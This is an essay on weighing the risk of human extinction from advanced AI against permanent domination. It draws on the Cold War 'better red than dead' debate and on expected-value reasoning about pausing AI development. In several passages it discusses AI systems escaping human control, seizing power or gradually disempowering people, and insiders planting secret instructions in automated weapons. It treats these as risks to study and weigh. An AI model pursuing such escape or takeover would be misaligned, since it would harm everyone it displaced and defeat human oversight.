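# Weighing loss of human control to AI against human extinction

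## What is being weighed against what?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises two fears. AI systems might escape human control and kill everyone, or people might live on under a power they can never remove, whether that power is a foreign government, a small group at home or the AI systems themselves. Some measures that make the first outcome less likely make the second more likely, so anyone who supports or opposes such a measure is weighing one against the other, if only implicitly.

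If the United States paused the development of more capable AI while China carried on, researchers would have time to learn how to build systems that do not turn on people. But an authoritarian rival would also have the chance to build more capable AI first and use it to subjugate everyone else. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that building AI carefully enough not to threaten humanity is in "genuine tension" with democracies' need to stay ahead of autocracies.

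In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues against a pause. He says that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that companies should slow down without stopping. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland would pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume, but only as fast as the United States needed to go to avoid losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

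Both parts of this trade-off are open to doubt. A pause by one side lowers the chance of extinction only if the other side's AI is less dangerous, since a system that escapes from a Chinese laboratory would kill Americans too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a rival's lead in AI would result in domination, because a marginal advantage in models still has to be turned into military power, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and alliances.

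The same trade-off arises within countries. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the reason as a tautology, that every means of preventing omnicide (the killing of everyone) requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere. Whoever can stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous system can probably stop them from doing many other things. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, cites the McCarthy period as a warning. There were many Soviet spies in the United States at the time, but in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. The warning is fair, but the country survived that threat, whereas extinction would leave nobody to judge in hindsight that the precautions had been too weak.

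### Four futures called doom

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a personal probability of disaster, but "doom" can refer to at least four different futures.

Extinction means that all humans die and leave no human descendants. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress how much extinction requires. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be enough. People are scattered across the planet and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroyed every government would still need another way to reach the survivors.

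In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* therefore treats the share of people who would die separately from the takeover itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes one version in which people survive. The AI systems place at least slight value on human welfare, and people live decently on meagre resources but have no control over the future.

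*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) names three of the losses that survivors could suffer. Incapacitation is the loss of the day-to-day ability to build a good life, including the ability to find food and shelter and form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Domination, for Bales, is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. The Cold War comparison needs a wider sense, in which domination is rule over people by any power they cannot remove. People can suffer one of these losses without another. If AI systems fed and housed people but otherwise ignored them, those people would be disenfranchised but hardly incapacitated. Bales also argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this remains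 speculative.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argue that the danger comes from interactions among many social systems, each of which drifts away from human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way this could happen. An institution hands some decisions to an AI system because the system decides better or faster. Other institutions do the same, each for good reasons. In time, the bodies through which people used to challenge decisions or change course stop working, and formal authority remains but carries no real power. People routinely delegate power and take it back, so on this account delegation amounts to disempowerment only when they can no longer take it back.

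The last of the four is rule by a few people who use AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power. Automated armies make this easier, because insiders could plant secret instructions in the systems that control the weapons, or a government could turn those systems on its own citizens. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds an economic route, in which AI does the work and ordinary people lose the leverage that democracy depends on, because the economy no longer needs them. A Chinese victory in an AI race, as imagined by those who fear it, also belongs here because the rulers would be human.

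By Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence over civilisation even if a single dictator wields all of it, so a measure of *human* control can be high in a world where almost nobody has any. Someone who fears AI takeover above all may see such a dictatorship as a partial success, though the people living under it may disagree.

### What "existential catastrophe" covers

The usual umbrella term is existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines it as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

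The word "potential" is hard to define. If a totalitarian government ruled the world forever, a splendid future would in one sense remain open, because the rulers could choose it tomorrow, though they almost certainly wouldn't. We could account for this by bringing probabilities into the definition and counting any steep fall in the expected value of the future. But then news that the universe is much smaller than we thought could qualify as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith raises both problems and leaves them unsolved.

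Permanent disempowerment does not automatically count as an existential catastrophe either. Carlsmith's argument has one premise that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and another that this would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects the AI systems to build a good future could accept the first and reject the second. Carlsmith himself objects to disempowerment that people did not choose. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might turn out to be right, but only if people choose it deliberately and with understanding.

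Permanence is a further claim that needs its own evidence. It is called lock-in, a state of the world that those living in it can no longer change, either for a very long time or forever. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a failure to recover by a given date does not show that recovery is impossible.

Since the umbrella is so wide, one probability can hide very different futures. Sienicki and Sienicki define the existential event as the union of extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human agency, which may overlap. For present purposes a simpler split will do:

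P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(people survive, but most of humanity's potential is gone for good)

Suppose two forecasters both put the total risk at 20%. One means an 18% chance of extinction and a 2% chance that humans survive without control, and the other means the reverse. They should probably want different policies. The total can also hide what a policy does. If a policy turned five percentage points of extinction risk into five points of permanent dictatorship, the total would be unchanged, and anyone who watched only the total would conclude that the policy had done nothing.

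Real estimates also combine extinction with loss of control. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues included a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a close variant of the question before the talks began. Neither result shows how much of the probability is extinction. Amodei's much-quoted figure of 10% to 25%, which appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, is broader still. It covers things going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and includes both failures of the AI itself and misuse by people, organisations and states.

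Conflating extinction with loss of control confuses arguments as well as numbers. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment. This is logically fine, but it lets a reader take an argument that one will happen as an argument that the other will. *Levels of Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a debate in which one side warns of extinction, the other replies that AI systems would probably keep people around, and both overlook that much of the original argument still applies to losing control. The post adds that some listeners already feel powerless, are fine with it, and do not see why losing control is a concern.

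### Three questions

Disputes about a trade like the pause mix three separate questions: which outcome is worse and by how much, how likely each outcome is under a given policy, and which policy one should choose.

The first question is about value. A convenient way to answer it is to give the relative badness of domination, k, which is the badness of domination divided by the badness of extinction. If k is 0.1, domination is a tenth as bad as extinction. A k above 1 would mean that people are better off dead than ruled, or at least that the world is better without people than with people who are ruled.

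Much of the disagreement over k comes from two views about what makes outcomes better or worse. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever enjoys it. The loss from extinction then includes all the good lives that people would have gone on to live, although flourishing AI successors might make up for some of it. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills but not for people who never exist, so a long tyranny that makes every generation miserable can be worse than extinction.

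Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about the second question, which is factual, so no theory of value will settle it. Neither wants extinction or Chinese supremacy. They differ over how many years of work safety requires and how much of the danger a domestic slowdown can remove.

Answering both questions still doesn't settle the choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of lasting domination from 5% to 15%. If we count domination as k times as bad as extinction and add the two risks, the pause lowers the total from 10.5 to 7.5 when k = 0.1, but raises it from 12.5 to 13.5 when k = 0.5. Adding the risks also needs a justification. One may distrust the method when the probabilities are little better than guesses, or hold that no government is entitled to gamble with everyone's life, whatever the total.

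### The Cold War parallel

Philosophers debated a similar choice during the Cold War. The West relied on nuclear deterrence, preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. This kept Soviet power at bay but carried some risk of a war that might kill everyone. The alternative was unilateral disarmament, in which the West would give up its nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. That would have reduced the risk of annihilation but raised the risk of Soviet rule. Bertrand Russell thought Soviet rule was the lesser evil, while Sidney Hook and Karl Jaspers were willing to risk annihilation to avoid it. Pressing ahead with AI roughly corresponds to deterrence, and a pause by one side to unilateral disarmament.

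The fit is closest when the feared ruler is a rival state. It loosens when the feared ruler is AI, for three reasons.

Hook and Jaspers feared a human ruler. A Soviet government needed workers and soldiers, and its leaders grew old and died. They needed the same air as their subjects and had their own reasons to keep the species going. AI systems might have none of these ties, so while Soviet rule was an alternative to annihilation, AI rule might lead to it. Bales points out that disenfranchisement could itself make extinction more likely, because it would take decisions away from people who care whether humanity continues.

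Millions of people also had direct experience of Soviet rule, and those who got out could describe the camps and informers as well as the weddings and summer holidays. A philosopher who called it worse than death, or better, had evidence to judge by. Nobody has lived under AI systems that hold decisive power. Past tyrannies are only a partial guide even to rule by a few people with AI, because every one of them depended on soldiers and police who could refuse an order.

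A government could also surrender. It could dismantle its missiles, accept terms and expect, with some confidence, that the other side would then have no reason to use its own. No government can surrender in this way to AI systems that do not yet exist, have made no demands and might not keep a bargain. Gradual disempowerment would not even involve a single moment of surrender. A government today can change the odds of AI takeover by building AI faster or slower, or under tighter or looser control, but it cannot secure its people's survival by submitting.

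## What did Cold War philosophers say about submission and annihilation?

In the winter of 1962 the magazine *Partisan Review* put seven questions about the Cold War to fifteen writers for a symposium, *The Cold War and the West*. The last was whether the issues at stake were "so decisive as to be worth a nuclear war". The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. headed his answer "Better red than dead?", by then the common way of putting the question. People had already argued over that slogan for several years, and several of the contributors rejected both it and its opposite.

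### The slogan

Someone who said "better red than dead" meant that life under Communist rule was preferable to death in a nuclear war. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist known for her study of totalitarianism, traced the reverse, "better dead than red", to the ancient belief that slaves are not human, so that people who lose their freedom also lose their human nature (Arendt 1962). She saw "better red than dead" as a reversal of the older saying.

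The press attributed the newer version to Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and leading campaigner against nuclear weapons. Christianity Today's *Nuclear Threat and Soviet Russia*, an attack on the disarmers by the retired navy chaplain H. H. Lippincott, cites a February 1958 report in *Time*. According to the report, Russell and the writer Philip Toynbee thought that nuclear disarmament would probably bring Communist domination, and that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. A few years later, The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* described Russell's public image as "better red than dead" Bertie, chief of the Communist sympathisers, and objected that his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) nowhere advocates surrender.

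According to *Civil Defense*, an article from the debate over how to protect civilians, George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the American policy of containing Soviet power, affirmed the slogan "better red than dead" in an interview with the *New York Times Magazine*. This is a critic's paraphrase, and the critic replies that the United States had so far managed to be neither red nor dead. The article adds that nobody faced the choice while only the Americans had the bomb, or while they had overwhelming superiority. Soviet long-range missiles, which the Sputnik launch of 1957 had shown to be practical, made it possible that somebody would soon face it.

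### Russell before and after the Soviet bomb

Russell disliked Soviet rule. Just after the Second World War he told the House of Lords that the Russians and Poles had committed atrocities on much the same scale as the Nazis. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, he was ready to threaten the Soviet Union with war.

*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* reconstructs this policy from his articles of 1945 and 1946. Russell wanted a world government with its own modern weapons, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle to it. He proposed that the Western powers form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If it still refused after "time for mature consideration", he thought war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Russell had supported the appeasement of Germany in the 1930s and regretted it. He now thought that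 giving way to Stalin would bring ever greater demands, until the West found one intolerable and went to war anyway.

The article concludes that Russell was proposing a conditional threat to prevent war, not an immediate attack. The two differ, but anyone who makes such a threat in earnest accepts some chance of having to carry it out. Russell and Albert Einstein both considered a few wars necessary evils, but Russell's threshold was lower. Einstein would have justified war only against an enemy bent on destroying life as such, while Russell thought a threat to modern civilisation was enough.

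By the late 1950s, Russell held that submission to the Soviet Union was preferable to war. His critics thought he had reversed himself, and Sidney Hook, his chief opponent, liked to recall that Russell had once urged the West to use its nuclear monopoly as a threat. In a passage from his 1959 book quoted by the Crimson, Russell explained that he had wanted "then as now" to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster, but that he needed new methods once both had that power.

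This is a good defence. In 1946 a war with the Soviet Union would have been terrible but one-sided, and humanity would have survived it. By 1958 each side had hydrogen bombs. Russell could therefore have favoured threatening war in 1946 and submitting in 1958 while believing throughout that Soviet rule was very bad and extinction much worse.

In January 1958 Russell had already suggested that everyone stop producing nuclear weapons, with Britain going first and alone if necessary, and that foreign troops leave a neutral Germany. In a letter that month, *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations* (Russell, 1958), he offered terms for talks, starting with an agreed end to nuclear tests. He preferred submission to war when critics allowed him only those two options, but he did not propose submission, and he put his effort into a disarmament movement that he hoped would avoid both.

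His most interesting argument, in the 1959 book, is about who may make the choice rather than which outcome is worse. He grants that the view "No World is better than a Communist world" is hard to refute in the abstract, but asks what right its holders have to impose it on everyone else "by the infliction of the death penalty upon all of them".

The step is about value, specifically authority: people who correctly judge death better than servitude would still not be entitled to act on that judgement for others. It does not depend on nuclear war killing everyone, since a war that killed half of humanity would kill many people who would rather have lived under Communism. One difficulty is that surrender also imposes one group's judgement on another, because people who would rather fight would have to live under a government they abhor. Another is that deterrence exposes people to a risk of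 death rather than executing them, and governments routinely expose their citizens to risks, though seldom to the risk of nuclear war.

### Was the choice real?

Hook, an American philosopher and fierce anti-Communist, opened the dispute in the spring of 1958 with an article in the *New Leader*, "Foreign Policy for Survival". A catalogue entry in the Russell Archives (2004) lists the July round, in which Russell wrote "Freedom to Survive" and Hook answered with "Bertrand Russell Retreats". Hook restated his case at length for *Partisan Review*.

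Hook (1962) wrote that the West was defending "the freedom to say 'no' to tyranny" and to be different, not capitalism or Christianity. As evidence, he said that Britain had given the Order of Merit to Russell, its severest critic, while the Soviet authorities had degraded the novelist Boris Pasternak and no Soviet writer had publicly defended him. Hook admitted that the democracies were full of injustice, but he argued that people could get rid of it as long as they could freely give and withhold consent.

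Hook thought such freedom worth dying for, and he used the war against Hitler to make his case. If fear of a nuclear holocaust justifies surrender, he argued, then those who died no less horribly resisting fascism could ask why anyone expected them to die fighting evils "*you* find perfectly tolerable to live under". He wrote that to call their war just while urging surrender to the Kremlin was "to mock the dead".

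But Hook did not think that anyone would have to die. He called the view that the West must choose between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", since the West had so far done neither. The balance of terror could last until both sides disarmed under controls. He thought it would last because the Communists believed that history was on their side and that they could win without a war. They would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory, and they could not even be sure of their own people's loyalty. So, he concluded, there would be no all-out war as long as the West kept its strength and its will to resist.

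All of this is factual, and Hook is more confident than his evidence warrants. The West was neither conquered nor at war in 1962, which shows that both outcomes could be avoided for a while, but not that the risk was small. A policy with a 1% chance of war each year would look like a success in almost any given year, yet over forty years it would lead to war about one time in three. Later events partly support Hook, since the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange and the peoples of Communist Europe largely freed themselves, which he had called "our best hope". But one good outcome is not enough to determine whether the policy was safe or lucky.

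Hook's argument against the alternative, unilateral disarmament, is stronger. Some unilateralists said that if the Soviet Union refused reasonable controls, the West should disarm anyway, even if Communism then ruled the world. Hook called this "criminal folly". He argued that it would give the Kremlin every reason to refuse controls and would not guarantee survival. The whole Western world, he warned, "unilateralists and all, may end up both Red and Dead", because the Chinese Communists, once they had nuclear weapons, were unlikely to be as peaceful towards Moscow as the West had been.

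The sociologist Dennis Wrong, who was much less hawkish, expected something similar. Wrong (1962) wrote that "better red than dead" would in practice probably mean accepting near-certain Communist domination in return for a few decades without the threat of nuclear war, until the Communist powers fell out. The Soviet Union and China did fall out, and in 1969, when both had nuclear weapons, their troops fought on their border.

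If Hook and Wrong are right, unilateral disarmament is a bad choice almost regardless of how bad annihilation is compared with domination, because it greatly raises the chance of domination and only temporarily lowers the chance of annihilation. But even if people who submit "may end up" dead, submission could still make their deaths much less likely. Hook argued that submission does not guarantee survival, but he never compared the chances of survival with and without it.

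Hook also tried to show that his opponents did not really care about freedom. Some said that the West was not free enough to justify a war, or that Khrushchev's rule would be milder than Stalin's. He replied that neither point matters if nuclear war is the greatest evil, since they would then refuse to fight even for a perfectly free West or against Stalin himself.

That criticism is fair against anyone who treats annihilation as incomparably bad, but it doesn't apply to anyone who weighs one risk against the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that disarmament would cut the chance of annihilation from 10% to 2% and raise the chance of domination from 5% to 40%. If we weight each risk by how bad the outcome would be and add the two, disarmament comes out ahead only when domination is less than about 0.23 times as bad as annihilation. Whether domination falls below that threshold depends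 very much on whether the ruler is Stalin or Khrushchev.

Finally, Hook denied that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that war would end all life and civilisation, because the result would depend on what people did. Given the state of the world in 1962, he was probably right. In *Nuclear existentialism*, a history of how philosophers responded to the bomb, Bousquet (2024) says that humanity's self-destruction became conceivable only with hydrogen bombs and the rough parity in arms that the two sides reached in the mid-1960s. The idea that soot from burning cities might block sunlight and cause worldwide famine came later still.

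But the disarmers did not need to be certain that a war would end humanity. Even a one-in-ten chance would make the war unlike any before it, and calling a prediction of certain extinction dogmatic does not rule out that chance. This matters because Hook's comparison with the war against Hitler assumes that some people will be alive and free afterwards.

### Life without freedom

Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had lived through Nazi rule, went further than Hook on the value of freedom and was much more pessimistic about the bomb. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), he argues that humanity will probably destroy itself unless it abolishes war, because deterrence can only delay the final war until a miscalculation or an act of desperation sets it off. He still rejects surrendering to totalitarian rule for the sake of safety. He treats the two dangers as equal. Taken literally, this sets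 k at 1, so the choice between them depends only on their probabilities.

In Bousquet's reconstruction, Jaspers argues that human beings are most themselves when they reach beyond life rather than merely trying to stay alive, and that a readiness for sacrifice is "the foundation of true humanity". Totalitarian rule destroys the freedom that makes this possible. It leaves a biological remnant that Jaspers calls "an artificial horror", worse than the life of animals in the wild. He concludes that we must not get rid of the bomb "at the cost of eliminating a truly human life", and that both the individual's existence and the existence of all life may be staked "for the sake of the life that is worth living".

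The opening premise is a value judgement, and many people would accept some version of it. The claim about total rule is harder to classify. Jaspers means "consummate" total rule, in which nothing escapes the rulers, so life under it contains no freedom by definition. Whether a Soviet victory would produce such a state is a question of fact. The Soviet Union of 1958, five years after Stalin's death, was a harsh dictatorship, but people there still fell in love, wrote poems they could not publish and told jokes about the government. The argument also depends on total rule lasting. Jaspers had reason to fear that it would, because, as he had warned in 1945, a world dictatorship would have no free countries outside it to liberate its people.

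Jaspers took his picture of totalitarianism from Arendt, but she did not draw his conclusion. She wrote that none of us can honestly say we believe people stop being human when they lose their freedom. Jaspers's conclusion depends on something close to that belief. If prisoners and subjects still love their children, their lives have worth that extinction would destroy, and the comparison between submission and extinction becomes one of degree.

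The last step has a further problem because Jaspers speaks of staking life and sacrificing it as though they were the same. People can stake all life for the sake of free life as long as there is some chance that free people will survive, but sacrificing all life would leave no free life for the sacrifice to serve. The argument can therefore support a policy of deterrence, which risks annihilation, but not fighting a war that everyone knows will be total.

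To reach that stronger conclusion, one has to hold, as Lippincott did, that refusing tyranny is worth doing whatever the consequences. He wrote that if all consciousness is about to end, it is nobler to go out "like moral men" than as voluntary slaves. This is "better dead than red" in its strongest form, and because it is purely a value judgement, no fact about fallout can refute it. Lippincott also predicted that a civilisation concerned only with self-preservation was certain to get itself extinguished, in which case submission would not save anyone.

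### Sacrifice with nobody left

If sacrifice gives human life its dignity, it matters whether sacrifice is possible in a nuclear war. Hans Morgenthau, a German-born political scientist and the leading American realist in international relations, thought it was not. He had argued for nuclear armament throughout the 1950s and had even considered limited atomic war. He changed his mind around 1960, probably in part because of Jaspers's *The Future of Mankind*, which he reviewed with great admiration. A few months later he published "Death in the Nuclear Age", which shares Jaspers's high view of sacrifice but undermines the argument Jaspers based on it.

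Morgenthau argues that people have always looked for ways to overcome death. Believers expect another life. Some people choose the cause they die for, which gives them some control over death. People also hope to live on in the memory of others or in what they have built. Modern secular societies have lost the religious hope, and nuclear war would destroy the other two ways of overcoming death.

Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018) reprints the central passages from Morgenthau, which contain two arguments. The first is about choice. Leonidas at Thermopylae and Socrates with his hemlock chose to die, which gave their deaths meaning, but the inhabitants of a bombed city make no such choice. The second is about memory. In the *Iliad*, Achilles avenges Patroclus and Priam mourns Hector. If a single blast had killed Patroclus, Hector and everyone who could remember them, Morgenthau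 writes, they would have died "not like men but like beasts".

The argument about choice applies to any large nuclear war, whether or not anyone survives. It also applies to the bombing of cities in the Second World War, and the novelist Mary McCarthy, another of the fifteen, supplied an answer to it. McCarthy (1962) observed that most of the conscripts and civilians who died in that war did not intend to die for liberty. Their deaths were still worth something to those who came after, because the Nazis fell and the concentration camps closed.

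That makes Morgenthau's argument about memory the most important one, and it holds only if the war kills everyone or nearly everyone. If half of humanity survived, many people would be left to mourn the dead.

Hook's *Partisan Review* piece disputes arguments like Morgenthau's without naming him. Hook calls it "a monstrous doctrine" to say that no ideal is worth dying for unless we can be sure of survivors, and that "right" and "wrong" mean nothing without them. He compares this to saying that when a ship is going down with all hands, passengers may do anything they like in the rush for the lifeboats. He adds that the doctrine is false as psychology, because those who gave their lives resisting great evils in the past had no certainty that anyone would survive, here or in the hereafter. In his view, the Jews who died fighting in the Warsaw Ghetto died more nobly than those who went to their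 deaths without fighting.

The lifeboat example counts against the sweeping claim that morality no longer applies if no one will survive. Trampling a child is wrong even if everyone drowns ten minutes later, because it hurts the child. But that reason lies entirely in the present, so the example doesn't answer Morgenthau's narrower point about acts whose purpose lies in the future. Dying so that others can be free loses its purpose if there are no others.

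The example of the Warsaw fighters does not settle the matter either. Their resistance did not endanger the species, and although they could not be certain that anyone would survive, they had good reason to think that somebody would. People did survive and remember them. Wrong objected that the old language of courage does not fit nuclear war at all, because earlier communities that fought to the death at least had a human encounter with their killers, whereas hydrogen bombs would kill millions mechanically within seconds.

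Hook undermines part of his own case a page later. He asks, if those who died fighting fascism could have foreseen that the survivors would capitulate to another despotism, "why should they have fought?" He means to shame the disarmers, but the question makes sense only if the point of those deaths depended on what later generations would do with their freedom. If the survivors' surrender would make a sacrifice pointless, it is hard to see how the sacrifice could have a point if nobody survived.

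Hook can still argue that if a war would probably leave free people alive somewhere, those who die in it may die for something. This position is respectable, but it depends entirely on his claim that predictions of total destruction are dogma.

McCarthy used the argument from sacrifice to defend choosing submission over nuclear war. She wrote that the ordinary man, given a free choice, would prefer a harsh life under Communism to incineration, and asked, "Who wouldn't?" Someone who took politics seriously would prefer it even more strongly, because the living can still agitate and go to Siberia for it. If the authorities eventually shot him, "his death at least would have some meaning". On this view, people who submit can still make the kind of sacrifice Jaspers prized, which nuclear war would make impossible.

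McCarthy had no survey to cite, but many millions of people lived under Soviet rule and did not choose death, which is some evidence for her view. The rest of her argument depends on whether opposition could accomplish anything under a victorious Communist government, and Hook denied that it could.

McCarthy did not want the West to surrender, and like Hook she thought it did not have to, but the two expected very different things from its existing policy. McCarthy thought a nuclear war much more likely than a Communist takeover and dismissed the choice between them as scholastic. She argued that the aims people fight for disappear in a total war. Neither Western values nor capitalism would survive an exchange of hydrogen bombs, so people would die from "a kind of inert necessity" and not for freedom.

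### Refusing both slogans

Arendt compared deciding between "better dead than red" and "better red than dead" to trying to square the circle. She argued that those who say "better dead than red" forget that risking your own life for your country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the human species for the same purposes. This point is about value, and it applies only where a war might be total. In that case it is a strong point, because posterity is part of what the traditional martyr dies for, so the martyr's justification does not extend to gambling with posterity.

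She thought "better red than dead" was no better. At the time, she said, it could only mean signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it. She does not explain why, but her reasoning is presumably close to Hook's view that announcing in advance that you will yield puts you at your enemy's mercy.

Arendt accused both sides of "reckless optimism". She argued that people who say they would rather be dead privately think that the losses may not be so great and that civilisation will survive, while people who say they would rather be red privately think that slavery will not be so bad and that freedom will not vanish for ever. In her view, the first group was ready to count its losses in the tens and hundreds of millions, and the second was ready to forget the camps.

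Arendt's charge fits the texts well. Hook says that freedom is worth dying for, but also that humanity would probably survive. Lippincott would accept the end of all consciousness, but also thinks that submission would destroy civilisation. On the other side, the unilateralists who pointed out that Khrushchev was no Stalin were making Soviet rule seem easier to bear. Jaspers is the exception. He regards annihilation as probable and total rule as unbearable, and still refuses to surrender. Arendt's observation does not show that any of these factual beliefs is false, but it does show that a person's choice of slogan is poor evidence of how bad he thinks domination is compared with extinction, because he may have settled the question by picturing one of the two outcomes as milder.

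Arendt concluded that no rational debate was possible as long as the weapons of war could not be used rationally, and that politics had to abolish war. Jaspers and Russell also wanted to abolish war, but that goal does not help a government that has to decide this year how many missiles to build.

The poet Robert Lowell (1962) wrote that no nation should possess or use the bomb, and that "we should rather die than drop our own bombs". He could not accept being a killer, so his answer would hold even if retaliation were certain to leave plenty of survivors. He did not say whether Soviet rule would be better or worse than death. He also did not mention that a country that will never use its weapons cannot deter anyone who knows this.

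The socialist critic Irving Howe (1962) took a more practical view. He rejected both the "anti-Communist crusade", which might well lead to nuclear war, and the campaign for unilateral disarmament, which rested on moral absolutes and largely ignored the effect on the balance of power. He had no patience with people who repeated either side's slogan. He granted that the choice between submission and annihilation might conceivably have to be made one day, but thought it pointless to make it in advance while there were still ways to avoid it. He wanted the United States to give up nuclear testing whatever other countries did, and he leaned towards Western disarmament in stages. He also wanted to keep Berlin out of Communist hands, but without a nuclear war. Schlesinger was more hawkish but gave much the same answer. He denied that the West faced the choice and thought that unilateral disarmament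 was the quickest way to bring it about.

Howe is right that nobody had to choose between certain death and certain servitude, but rejecting the slogans did not let him avoid trading one risk against the other. He proposed to stop testing while the Soviet Union continued, or to disarm in stages in the hope that it would follow. Either policy meant accepting a somewhat higher chance of Soviet gains in return for a somewhat lower chance of war. Schlesinger wanted to keep arming until there was a reliable system of general disarmament, which meant accepting the opposite trade.

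Wrong wrote that believing nothing would justify a nuclear war rules out a first strike but settles almost nothing else about policy. He argued that some risk of nuclear destruction would always remain unless a world government formed or humanity forgot how to build the weapons. The real problem was how to balance that risk against the risk of Communist expansion. He thought the arms race might already have reached the point where the West could reduce one risk only by increasing the other. Two decades later, philosophers such as Gregory Kavka, Douglas Lackey and Jeff McMahan asked how to choose in that situation.

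## How should one choose between a likelier lesser disaster and a less likely greater one?

The English philosopher Anthony Kenny thought that the risks of keeping nuclear weapons far outweighed the worst risks of giving them up, because the aftermath of a nuclear war would be an evil out of proportion to any political goal. Douglas Lackey (1986), reviewing Kenny's book in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, objected that Kenny had compared how bad the outcomes were but not how likely they were. Kenny therefore never answered those who said that nuclear war was quite unlikely with deterrence, and that a Soviet attack was nearly certain without it.

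Knowing which outcome is worse is not enough to choose a policy, because we also need to know how likely each outcome is under each policy. A patient with a painful knee may reasonably have an operation that carries a tiny risk of death, although death is far worse than a bad knee. In *The Ethics of the Bomb*, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1990) reports that most students in his Dartmouth College course on nuclear deterrence thought all-out nuclear war would be worse for most people than Soviet domination. Defenders of deterrence usually accept this but argue that war is very unlikely under deterrence, while disarmament would make domination much more likely. If they are right, the choice is between a small risk of a greater harm and a larger risk of a lesser one.

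### The expected-value test

The standard way to make such a choice is to multiply the badness of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, as in the earlier examples. Extinction counts as 1, domination as k and a future with neither as 0. Policy A holds firm, as deterrence does, or pressing ahead with AI. It carries a chance eA of extinction and a chance dA of domination. Policy B yields, by disarming or pausing, and its chances are eB and dB. The expected badness of each policy is then:

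A: eA + k × dA

B: eB + k × dB

A is the better policy when its total is lower. Rearranging gives the condition

k > (eA − eB) / (dB − dA)

The top of the fraction is the extinction risk that yielding removes, and the bottom is the domination risk that it adds. If yielding reduced both risks, there would be no trade-off to calculate. A future in which domination leads to human extinction should count only as extinction, so that it isn't counted twice.

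Two invented cases show how much the answer can vary.

| Case | Policy | Extinction | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (hold firm) | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | B (yield) | 0.5% | 20% | 20.5% |
| 2 | A (hold firm) | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | B (yield) | 1% | 12% | 13% |

In case 1, yielding removes 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk and adds 19 points of domination risk, so it is the better choice only if domination is less than about 0.08 (1.5/19) times as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks domination is a tenth as bad should hold firm, since the totals are 2.1 for holding firm (A) and 2.5 for yielding (B), but at a twentieth as bad the totals are 2.05 and 1.5, which favors yielding.

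In case 2, yielding removes nine points of extinction risk and adds ten points of domination risk, so the threshold is 9/10. Even someone who thinks domination is half as bad as extinction should yield, because the totals are 11 for A and 7 for B, but the same person should hold firm in case 1. A person can therefore believe that it is better to be red than dead and consistently support deterrence in one situation and disarmament in another.

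A footnote in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) gives an example that bears on why we should multiply badness by probability. A sadistic dictator offers a group of 100 people two lotteries. In one, he draws a name from a hat and executes that person. In the other, he draws a number from 0 to 99 and executes the whole group if the number is 54. Everyone has a 1% chance of dying either way, so they have little self-interested reason to prefer one lottery to the other.

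That is a good argument for treating one certain death as equivalent to a 1% chance of a hundred deaths. It is less convincing if the hundred people are the last on Earth, because the 1% chance is then also a chance of losing everything that would have come after them. But we can still multiply probability by badness, since anyone who thinks the lost future matters can count it as part of the badness of extinction, which makes k smaller.

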